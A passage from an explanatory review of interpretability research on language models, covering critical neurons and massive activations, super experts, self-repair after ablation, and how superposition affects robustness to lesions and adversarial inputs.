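|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 10.88 | 1,480,000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 12.37 | 401 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Llama-3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave each token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged Llama-3-8B has a perplexity more than ten times that, which means it confidently predicts wrong tokens rather than merely having lost its knowledge of the language. When asked for the capital of France, the damaged Llama-3.3-70B produced a row of backslashes.

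Performance collapses suddenly once enough critical neurons are silenced. Llama-3.2-1B has four critical neurons and an intact perplexity of 17.9. Silencing any one of them raised perplexity to at most 18.5, and silencing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but silencing all four raised it to 1.6 million.

Not every model has such a clear weak point. When Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold rise in perplexity instead of a tenfold one, they found no set of neurons sufficient to cause it among the 1,000 highest-ranked in Qwen2.5-32B. In Gemma-7B, the same three neurons were enough even for a 10²⁰-fold rise.

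### What counts as a neuron

Qin and colleagues report that the five critical neurons of Llama-3-8B make up 2.21 × 10⁻⁸ of all its neurons, which implies a total of 226 million. But the model has 32 layers with 14,336 hidden MLP units each, or about 459,000 in total. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) define neurons more broadly, counting each row or column of the attention and MLP matrices, and still find only 1,245,184 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same dimensions.

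One possible explanation is that Qin and colleagues count a unit again at every position in the text. Silencing five neurons could then mean changing five numbers at particular positions, which would be an even smaller lesion than it sounds. Their conference slides call the figure a share of parameters, but five out of 8 billion parameters would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The perplexities don't depend on this total, but the percentages can't be compared with those of other studies.

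Ji and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, code and other languages, listed the neurons that were among the most active in their block on all four, and silenced a growing share of the list. They call the neurons whose removal disables the model "keystone neurons", and found 30 of them in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 90 in the version trained to follow instructions. Silencing those 90 lowered the model's score on the MMLU exam questions from 71.3% to zero, while silencing 90 random neurons lowered it only to 70.6%.

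Silencing random neurons sometimes did more damage. In Qwen3-8B, silencing 126 of them left the MMLU score unchanged but cut accuracy on competition mathematics from 94.2% to 63.8%. Perplexity was also a poor measure of damage to that model. Silencing its keystone neurons reduced its score to zero on every test but raised its perplexity on web text only from 15.7 to 19.5.

Guessing on MMLU would give 25%, so the damaged models' score of zero evidently means they had stopped producing answers that the test could recognise. They may still have contained the knowledge without being able to express it.

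### Why a few numbers carry so much

The likely cause is massive activations, a handful of numbers in the residual stream that grow thousands of times larger than the rest at the first token of a text and a few other tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they arise in Llama and Qwen models.

An early MLP block creates these very large activations. The block computes two lists of numbers from its input and multiplies them together, so doubling the input along a certain direction quadruples the output. Only a few tokens line up with that direction. Unusually large weights at the block's exit then write the result into a few channels, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream. These weights match what Mengxia Yu and colleagues had called super weights, single parameters whose removal can badly damage a whole model.

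Residual connections carry the massive activations forward. Later blocks add outputs that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller in those channels, so the values barely change until a block near the end cancels them by adding their negatives. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 attention and MLP blocks, the massive activations appear at block 4 and disappear at block 62.

In between, normalisation makes the massive values nearly constant. If a stream of 4,096 numbers contains one value of 1,000 and the others are about 1, its Euclidean length is about 1,002. Normalisation rescales that length to 64, the square root of 4,096, so the large number becomes about 64 and the others about 0.06. Without the large number, the others would have stayed at about 1. The next block therefore receives almost the same input at this token whatever the text is about.

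Attention heads use this constant. The weights a head gives to different tokens must add up to 1, even when none of the tokens are relevant. In that case, most heads learn to put their attention on the first token, whose contribution to the output is close to zero. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* describes this pattern, called an attention sink, as a way for a head to abstain.

Losing the sink would disturb many heads at once. A head might put 95% of its attention on the first token, the sink, and 5% on the rest of the text. If the sink disappears and the other tokens keep their proportions, their share rises from 5% to 100%. A head that added very little to the residual stream now adds twenty times as much, and later layers received no such input during training.

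An experiment on LLaMA-3.2-1B supports part of this account. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) changed one number in the first token's input to the MLP block that creates the massive activations. When that number was above −2.5, the first token received about 89% of the attention in the next block. When it was below −7.5, the massive activations vanished and the first token's share of attention fell to about 46%. Massive activations seem to produce about half of the sink in that block, and something else produces the rest.

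The critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found fit the same account. Most of them are at the exits of MLP blocks in the first and last layers, where massive activations begin and end. The size of their outputs also seems to matter more than the sign. In Llama-3.3-70B, silencing the seven critical neurons raised perplexity from 5.5 to 3.85 million, but reversing the sign of their outputs without changing their size raised it only to 25.8. Massive values in several channels could also explain why the collapse is sudden, because one surviving channel can still dominate the normalised stream. Qin and colleagues mention attention sinks only as a possible connection for future work, so this link remains an inference.

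When Ji and colleagues replaced the outputs of keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with their average values, accuracy was still zero. This seems to be evidence against the idea that these neurons simply supply a constant, but the averages came from text that the model had generated, and they wouldn't restore a value that is huge only at the first token. Keystone sets are also larger than the sets that Qin and colleagues found, and may include neurons that matter for other reasons.

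### Mixture-of-experts models have the same weak points

Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* that dividing a layer's MLP into many experts doesn't spread the risk across them. In each model they studied, a few experts in the early layers produced the massive activations. They call these super experts and identify them by their extreme outputs. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 3 among its 6,144 experts, and DeepSeek-R1 has 10 among 15,677.

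Removing the three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B eliminated its massive activations. Its average score on nine tests fell from 70.2% to 55.0%, and its score on primary-school mathematics fell from 89.6% to 42.4%. Removing random experts left the average at 70.4%. Removing super experts did far more harm to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Its average on five difficult tests fell from 75.6% to 1.8%, although its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. Removing random experts left its average at 75.5%. A small error at each token may barely affect the prediction of ordinary text but still ruin a chain of reasoning thousands of tokens long.

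The thousands of other experts don't protect the model, because none of them performs a missing super expert's function. Later training didn't change which experts were super experts, or which neurons were critical in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models. The dependence therefore evidently forms during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

### Can a different design remove them?

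If attention heads form sinks because they have no other way to contribute almost nothing, a designer can build in another way. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a learned factor that can fall close to zero, so the head can contribute almost nothing wherever its attention goes. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss instead gives each head a learned sink value that competes with the real tokens for attention, so no token has to serve as the sink.

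Gating shrinks massive activations, but its effect on sinks is less consistent. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), gating reduced both in Pythia-410M, a small language model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that a gate cut the average largest activation in small models from 74.9 to 36.2. Attention to the sink fell by 17%, within the variation between training runs. Attention residuals reduced the largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9 but left the sink slightly stronger.

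Massive activations and sinks can therefore occur separately. Sun and colleagues reached the same conclusion by changing where the network normalises its stream, which suppressed massive activations but preserved the sinks. They found that either could be suppressed without making the model worse at predicting text. Removing sinks can still harm performance if the network has no substitute for them. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), eliminating sinks always lowered performance, while moderately weakening them improved it.

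These experiments measured activations, attention and performance in intact models, so they don't show whether the redesigned models would survive a targeted lesion. Shrinking the massive activations should remove one reason for collapse, but a network could come to depend just as heavily on a few of its gates. A direct test would train two models the same way, one with gates and one without, and run the search for critical neurons on both.

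### Why chance rarely finds the weak point

A network can tolerate large random lesions and still have a fatal weak point, because a random lesion rarely includes all of the critical neurons. Suppose a model collapses only when it loses four particular neurons, as Llama-3.2-1B does. A random lesion that removes a fraction *f* of all neurons includes all four with a probability of about *f*⁴, which is one in 100 million for a 1% lesion, one in 10,000 for a 10% lesion and one in 16 for a 50% lesion. A random lesion is therefore unlikely to include all four unless it also destroys much of the network.

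Averages over random lesions can also hide rare, severe failures. When Qin and colleagues silenced 1,000 random MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity averaged 113 over 100 trials, with a standard deviation of 191. The intact model's perplexity is 17.9 and a lesion rarely lowers it, so such a wide spread means most of the increase came from a minority of the trials.

Pruning is even less likely than chance to remove the critical neurons if it scores weights by their size or the size of their inputs. The weights that create massive activations are unusually large, so magnitude pruning keeps them. Activation-aware pruning also protects the connections that carry very large inputs. The score that Siam and colleagues used does not protect the critical neurons, because a neuron that is equally active on every kind of text gets a middling score.

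## Do later layers repair the damage, or was the compensation already there?

When the critical neurons of a large model are removed, nothing else compensates for their loss. Other parts also contribute a great deal to an answer, but removing them does little harm because later components compensate, an effect called self-repair. Experiments suggest that much of self-repair comes from components that already counteract the part in the intact network and do so less once it is removed. Before those experiments, self-repair looked like a backup system that switches on after damage.

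### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while working out how GPT-2-small completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. They traced this task to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, including three "name movers" that supply the right name. To check that they had found every name mover, they replaced the outputs of all three with averages from sentences about other people. In the intact model, the right name scored 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average, and the lesion reduced this gap by only 5%.

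After the lesion, other heads copied the name. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Four of these had behaved much like name movers even before the lesion, while the rest had copied either name or mainly the wrong one. Two further heads made the right name less likely in the intact model, perhaps to limit the penalty for confident mistakes. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout.

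### The Hydra effect

Self-repair does not require dropout. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a larger model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. Dropout may still strengthen self-repair in models trained with it.

McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual statements, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is removed and everything after it can respond. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The two would be equal if later layers did not respond to the loss, and the total effect should be larger if later layers depended on the missing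 output.

Two responses accounted for the difference. When the researchers removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. They named this after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the top answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

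The main source of compensation changed with the depth of the lesion. After lesions to earlier layers, more of it came from increased contributions by other attention layers. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from the MLP blocks, mainly because their opposing effect had weakened.

### A head that suppresses repeated words

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained how one of the two GPT-2 heads that lower the right name's score does so. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". This copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text.

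In the naming task, the name movers copy the right name and the two opposing heads then suppress it. Removing the name movers leaves the opposing heads less to suppress, so they lower the right name's score by less. McDougall and colleagues found that this weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the task.

The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves. The name movers therefore partly cause the backup heads' inactivity in the intact model. It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues edited these heads' input to remove the direction that raises the name's score, but most of the heads behaved almost the same.

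### Normalisation and a few opposing neurons

These studies covered narrow tasks or removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models and measured the results on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. They defined self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct word's score and the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

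Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, including heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention or MLP block follows. Only the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its length, can compensate for the removal of these last-layer heads. A head's output often points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. Dividing by this smaller length then enlarges everything that remains.

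A small change in the stream's length can offset much of the loss from removing a head. Suppose the right word's score is 15 and the head supplies 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5, but if the stream also becomes shorter and normalisation enlarges the rest by 2%, the score is 14.79. It has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no later component changed what it computed. Zeroing a head can even shorten the stream so much that the score rises, as Rushing and Nanda found with a last-layer head that had been raising the right word's score.

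In many layers, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because they had to limit extreme values to the range 0–100% to get a usable average.

Another part of self-repair came from MLP neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this cancellation. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP block offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible varied from text to text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

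Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token. It was sometimes close to zero, and sometimes it more than offset the original loss, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

### Every ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that removing a part completely may not show whether a later unit switches on when the part fails or responds in proportion to the part's signal. Removal gives only two measurements, one with the part and one without it, and both kinds of unit can look identical at those two points. Telling them apart requires intermediate amounts of damage.

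Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they identified one or two MLP neurons, the core, that accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. They could then set the core to any value on a scale, which they call the dose:

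- At +1, the core has its normal activation for the statement.
- At 0, it has the midpoint between its activations for the two partners, so it carries no information about which is true.
- At −1, it has the activation that belongs to the partner, so its signal is reversed.

At each dose, they measured how much a later unit contributed to the right answer. To do this, they replaced the unit's activation with the one it takes on the partner statement, whose core they had set to the same dose. They then recorded how far the right answer's lead over the wrong one fell. A positive contribution supports the right answer and a negative one opposes it. Between −1 and +1, the contribution followed a straight line:

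contribution = constant + slope × dose.

Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight, because it works against the core's signal, and a unit with a positive slope a relay, because it passes the signal on. The table shows the contributions of two counterweights, calculated from their fitted lines. The Gemma unit has a constant of −0.195 and a slope of −0.653, and the Mistral unit has a constant of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093.

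| Dose | Core's signal | Gemma unit | Mistral unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | normal | −0.848 | +0.002 |
| 0 | removed | −0.195 | +0.095 |
| −1 | reversed | +0.458 | +0.188 |

The Gemma unit always pushes against the core. Normally the core favours the right answer, so the unit pushes against that answer. When the core's signal is reversed, the core favours the wrong answer, so the unit's opposition supports the right one. The unit's contribution changes sign at a dose of about −0.3, but the slope is the same throughout. With the core reversed, Gemma still favoured the right answer on average, and overriding this unit cut the right answer's remaining lead by 31% on true statements and 22% on false ones.

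The Mistral unit shows how a counterweight can look like a dormant backup. It contributes almost nothing in the intact model because its constant and its response to the core cancel out. Removing the core's signal leaves the constant, so the unit appears to turn on. If it were a switch, it might still contribute nothing at a dose of +0.5, whereas the line predicts 0.049, about half of its contribution at a dose of zero.

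### How well the line fits

Of the 81 later units in the four models, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for language models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights raise or lower the scores of words about truth and falsehood.

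The researchers fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, with one slope per unit but separate constants for true and false statements, and then tested it at +0.5 and −0.5. The share of variation the lines explained at the new doses ranged from 65% in Mistral to 91% in Llama. The typical error was 9% of the unit's full range. Slightly curved lines predicted the new doses better, so the response is only approximately linear. Beyond −1 it levels off, and the linear rule no longer applies.

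The models' weights also suggest that the coupling exists before any lesion. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which each core neuron writes with the directions each later unit reads. Units that matched the core more closely tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match gives the rough order of the slopes but not their signs or exact sizes.

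Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three units where Ahmad and colleagues checked for its effect. This doesn't contradict the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported, because the two percentages are shares of different things and because reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas deleting it usually does. Normalisation therefore remains a separate cause of self-repair after ordinary lesions.

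The main experiment covered one task and read the answer from a single word, which leaves open whether the rule holds when models write longer text. Another experiment tested GPT-2's naming circuit. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. This supports the view that much of the backup in that circuit was already present before the damage, though three heads remain unexplained.

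The dose scale may also explain some of the noise in earlier studies, because the usual replacement values correspond to different doses on different inputs. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to zero on both statements gives a dose of −2 on the true one, which more than reverses the signal, but +2 on the false one, which doubles it.

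### Neighbouring layers partly cancel each other

Whole layers can also oppose each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between what each layer adds to the residual stream and what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens of text. A negative cosine means that the two outputs partly oppose each other. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. Typical values ranged from −0.3 to −0.15, and the lowest was −0.4. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average.

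If the outputs of two neighbouring layers have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 between them means that the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one added. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of each model. It develops through training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through, had begun to appear by 21% and strengthened from there.

A negative cosine alone doesn't show that one layer responds to the other. Patrawala and colleagues therefore varied how much of a layer's output reached the next layer, from zero to twice the normal amount. The next layer's correction grew almost in proportion to the output it received. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer often added something similar to it instead, especially early in the network. This resembles the counterweights, which also oppose a signal when it is present and support the answer when it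 is gone. The researchers caution that such a large change puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, and that a separate kind of self-repair could explain the result.

The correction is also selective. The next layer almost completely reversed some components of the earlier output and reinforced others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this idea.

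GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models show no consistent correction between neighbouring layers. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout, which both designs include, may be the reason. Nobody has tested this by training the same model with and without dropout. GPT-2 has backup heads but lacks this pattern, so self-repair can't depend on neighbouring layers cancelling each other.

Where the pattern exists, it may help explain why removing neighbouring layers together does more harm than their separate effects would predict, as Su and colleagues found. When one layer is removed, the next can adjust, but not if it is removed too. This can be only part of the explanation, because the extra harm that Su and colleagues measured extended over several layers.

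### When the damage comes too early

Later components can offset a loss only if they still receive enough information. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied this in six tabular foundation models, which are transformers that predict one column of a table from labelled example rows. They trained a separate decoder for each layer, skipped one layer at a time, and decoded a prediction after every later layer to distinguish repaired losses from layers that were never needed.

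After many lesions to middle and later layers, accuracy fell and then recovered over the following layers, most clearly in TabPFN(v2). The skipped layers in these cases were not redundant, because accuracy would then have stayed level. Skipping an early layer, especially the first, usually caused a loss that later layers did not recover. Two of the six models, TabICL and LimiX-2M, tolerated early lesions better. Both process the table more thoroughly before it reaches these layers, so they depend less on the first one.

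This kind of recovery can happen without counterweights if several layers improve the prediction in similar ways, because later layers can then redo some of a missing layer's work. Balef and colleagues trained a small model that ran a single layer six times, and it performed almost as well as a model with six different layers. Rushing and Nanda had proposed a similar explanation for language models, in which each layer reduces the error left in the current prediction. They also noted evidence against it as a general rule, since heads that do basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, did not seem to be repaired.

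### If removing a part does little, did the part do little?

What a small loss shows about a component depends on why the loss was small. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, so the intact network gains only 0.3 from the head. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the lesion lowers the score by 0.3. That correctly measures the head's net contribution but underestimates its direct effect.

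Suppose instead that the later neuron does nothing until the head is lost, and then adds 0.7. The lesion again causes a net drop of 0.3, but the head contributed the full 1 in the intact network, so it would be wrong to infer that the head did little. The dose experiments suggest that many apparent backups are closer to the neuron that subtracts, so the lesion result is often a fair measure of the part's net effect, but it is still a poor guide to what the part computes.

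Relays cause the opposite error. If a later unit passes on a part's signal, removing the part also removes what the relay would have added, so the damage exceeds the part's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda think repair is usually a manageable problem for researchers who only want to know which parts a task depends on. A few parts matter far more than the rest, so they tend to stand out even when much of the damage from removing them is repaired. Moderately important parts are easier to misjudge, and on narrow tasks the repair can be complete. Rushing and Nanda recommend either not replacing a part's output with zero or holding the normalisation factor at its original value during the lesion.

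A layer's direct effect alone is also an unreliable measure of its importance. McGrath and colleagues found that early attention layers in Chinchilla had almost no direct effect on the answer, yet removing them did great damage because later layers depended on their output.

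## Does packing many features into few neurons make a network fragile?

The effect of removing a neuron is also hard to interpret when the neuron has several unrelated functions. These "polysemantic" neurons are common in language models. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as "past tense", that the network represents as a direction in activation space. With more directions than neurons, the directions can't all be at right angles, so features overlap and share neurons.

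Superposition could make a network fragile, because losing one neuron affects many features. It could also make the network robust if, as connectionists expected, spreading each feature over many neurons reduces the damage from losing any one neuron. The outcome depends mainly on how much spare capacity the network has.

### Five features in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to pass five features through two neurons and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the networks represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and left out the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

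The overlap between features causes interference. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so activating one feature also makes each neighbour appear active at 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) of the first feature's strength. The network can filter out these small false signals with an activation function that outputs zero below a threshold. This works as long as few features are active at once, which is why superposition appears only when features are rare.

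Suppose that feature A points along the first neuron and that a lesion removes the second.

| Feature | Direction before the lesion | What remains | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| C | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0.65 |
| D | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | 0.65 |
| E | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The features keep half of their squared length on average, but the network can no longer tell some of them apart. A is unharmed, but C and D now produce the same number. B and E also produce the same number as each other, and both resemble a weak A.

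If each of the two neurons held only one feature, the lesion would erase one feature completely and leave the other intact. The pentagon also ends up with one intact feature, but it loses more because it stored more features before the lesion.

### The same lesion in a large network

With only two neurons, the damage depends heavily on how the features line up with them, but in a large network the effects of chance alignment average out. Suppose a layer has *n* neurons, every feature is a random direction of length 1, and *k* features are active at strength 1. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the feature's component along that neuron and adds up the results.

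The feature itself contributes 1 to this sum. Every other active feature contributes the overlap between its direction and this feature's direction, which is zero on average and has a variance of 1/*n*. These variances add, so the total interference has a variance of about *k*/*n*, and the ratio of the squared signal to this variance is about *n*/*k*.

Now remove a random fraction *f* of the neurons. The signal falls to about 1 − *f*, and the variance of the interference falls to (1 − *f*)*k*/*n* because each overlap has fewer terms. The new ratio is

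(1 − *f*)² ÷ ((1 − *f*)*k*/*n*) = (1 − *f*)*n*/*k*.

An undamaged layer with (1 − *f*)*n* neurons would have the same ratio, so the damaged layer behaves like a narrower one, except that its whole signal is weaker. The damage is also spread evenly across features. If half of 1,000 neurons are lost, about 95% of features keep between 46% and 54% of their squared length.

For example, suppose 1,000 neurons store 10,000 features, of which 10 are active at a time, and the next layer counts a feature as present if its reading is more than half the average remaining signal. Interference will sometimes push an absent feature's reading over this threshold, causing a false alarm.

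| Neurons removed | Signal-to-interference ratio | False alarms per input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 75% | 25 | 62 |
| 90% | 10 | 570 |

If the same layer stored one feature per neuron, it could hold only 1,000 features, and losing half its neurons would permanently remove 500 of them. With superposition, the same lesion causes about two false alarms per input, so superposition doesn't necessarily make a network fragile under random lesions.

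A network is fragile if it has few neurons to spare. If a task requires at least *r* neurons per active feature, a layer with *n* neurons and *k* active features can lose a fraction 1 − *rk*/*n* of its neurons. With 1,000 neurons and a required ratio of 25, it can lose 75% of them when 10 features are active, 50% when 20 are active, and none when 40 are. The number of stored features doesn't appear in the formula, but if features are equally common, storing more of them means more are active at once.

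This could help explain why networks that memorise their examples or learn harder tasks tolerate less damage, as Morcos and colleagues and Jankowski and colleagues found, if such networks have more features active at once. It also predicts that features under superposition should all keep working at first and then fail at about the same time, because they have about the same ratio. With one feature per neuron, the number of working features would instead fall in proportion to the number of neurons lost.

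### Where real networks differ

Features in real networks don't point in random directions. In an MLP block, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of language models form as sparse a set of features as the ones sparse autoencoders find. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

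In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured how widely features spread when a network has to compress them. They trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at each position. Most neurons responded to one recognisable thing, such as loud noises or verbs of planning. They then trained an ordinary block of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse blocks, and treated each sparse neuron as a feature.

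In the ordinary block, about 20 neurons carried about 80% of a feature's activity, and about 150 features produced about 80% of each neuron's activity. So each feature depended on far fewer neurons than the calculation assumes. If 20 neurons carried equal shares of a feature, losing a random half of the block's neurons would leave 6 to 14 of the 20 about 96% of the time. Random damage would still rarely erase the feature, but a lesion targeted at those 20 neurons would remove most of it.

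The calculation also assumes that features occur independently and with equal strength. Korznikov and colleagues found that features which often occur together tend to share neurons, so the interference between them may not average out. The critical neurons of large models produce such extreme values that averaging over other neurons cannot make up for their loss.

Finally, the next layer must adjust to the weaker signal. If its threshold stays at half the original signal strength, it will miss about half of the active features once half the neurons are gone. Normalisation can restore the size of the whole residual stream, but it can't restore a damaged block's share of that stream.

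### Dropout makes room for copies

Dropout should make a network spread each feature over more neurons, because it penalises reliance on any single unit. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, compare this to sending a message through a noisy channel. If each layer drops a fraction *D* of its neurons and the network encodes information without redundancy, only (1 − *D*)ᴺ of the information survives *N* layers. With enough redundancy, each layer can correct the errors of the one before, so 1 − *D* survives regardless of depth. At a dropout rate of 20%, ten layers would preserve 11% of the information without redundancy and 80% with enough of it.

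Marshall and Kirchner confirmed that a network can learn such a code. They trained a very deep network to pass on its input despite dropout, and the information did not shrink exponentially from layer to layer. They also studied networks that compress and reconstruct small photographs, and found that higher dropout rates concentrated the variation in activations into fewer independent directions. If 100 neurons all carry the same signal, one direction accounts for all the variation, while 100 unrelated signals of equal strength need 100 directions.

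Copying would produce this pattern, but so would a network that represented fewer features. Marshall and Kirchner did not count how many neurons each feature used.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, did estimate the number of features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculated each feature's share *p*ᵢ of the total activity. The entropy of these shares is

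*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

and the effective number of features is *F* = *e*ᴴ. Four features with equal shares give *F* = 4. If one has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, *F* is only 2.6, because rare or weak features need less capacity. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, and a value above 1 means that features have to overlap. In toy models where the right answer was known, the estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

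Bereska and colleagues applied this measure to small networks with 16 to 128 hidden units. The networks had learned three tasks, each of which was to determine whether a group of four binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. As the dropout rate rose, the effective number of features fell steadily, by up to 50%, and most sharply in the narrowest networks.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so this doesn't conflict with the idea that dropout makes neurons polysemantic. Suppose four neurons represent two features as (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½). Every neuron responds to both features, but the two directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere. Removing any one neuron leaves each feature with 75% of its squared length, and the network can still tell them apart. The drawback is that four neurons hold only two features.

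Bereska and colleagues suggest that dropout makes each feature take up more room, so fewer fit and the network stops representing the less important ones. They draw on *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which describes features as competing for limited capacity. The explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly. Accuracy also fell as the dropout rate rose, so the networks may have had fewer features partly because they had learned less.

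If the explanation is right, dropout protects against lesions by giving each feature more copies and by leaving fewer features to interfere with one another. Neither study removed neurons after training to see whether the networks with fewer effective features tolerated the loss better.

### Lesions and adversarial inputs

More researchers have studied how superposition affects a network's vulnerability to adversarial inputs than to lesions. Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a network fail. Results about them don't automatically apply to lesions, because an attacker chooses the disturbance that does the most harm, while a random lesion disturbs features in unrelated ways.

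Suppose that 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and that a disturbance changes the strength of each by 0.1. Each change then raises or lowers the target's reading by 0.01. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical total is 0.1. An attacker can choose the signs so that the changes add up to 1, which is as strong as the target itself. The same network could therefore tolerate random lesions well and still be easy to attack.

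Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attack in toy models that passed 100 features through 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the models more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. Conversely, adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs among the training examples, made the models store fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the adversarially trained one.

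Gorton and Lewis could not directly change superposition in real image classifiers. They found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks more accurately, which suggests that these networks had less superposition. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show that reducing superposition would make such a network more robust.

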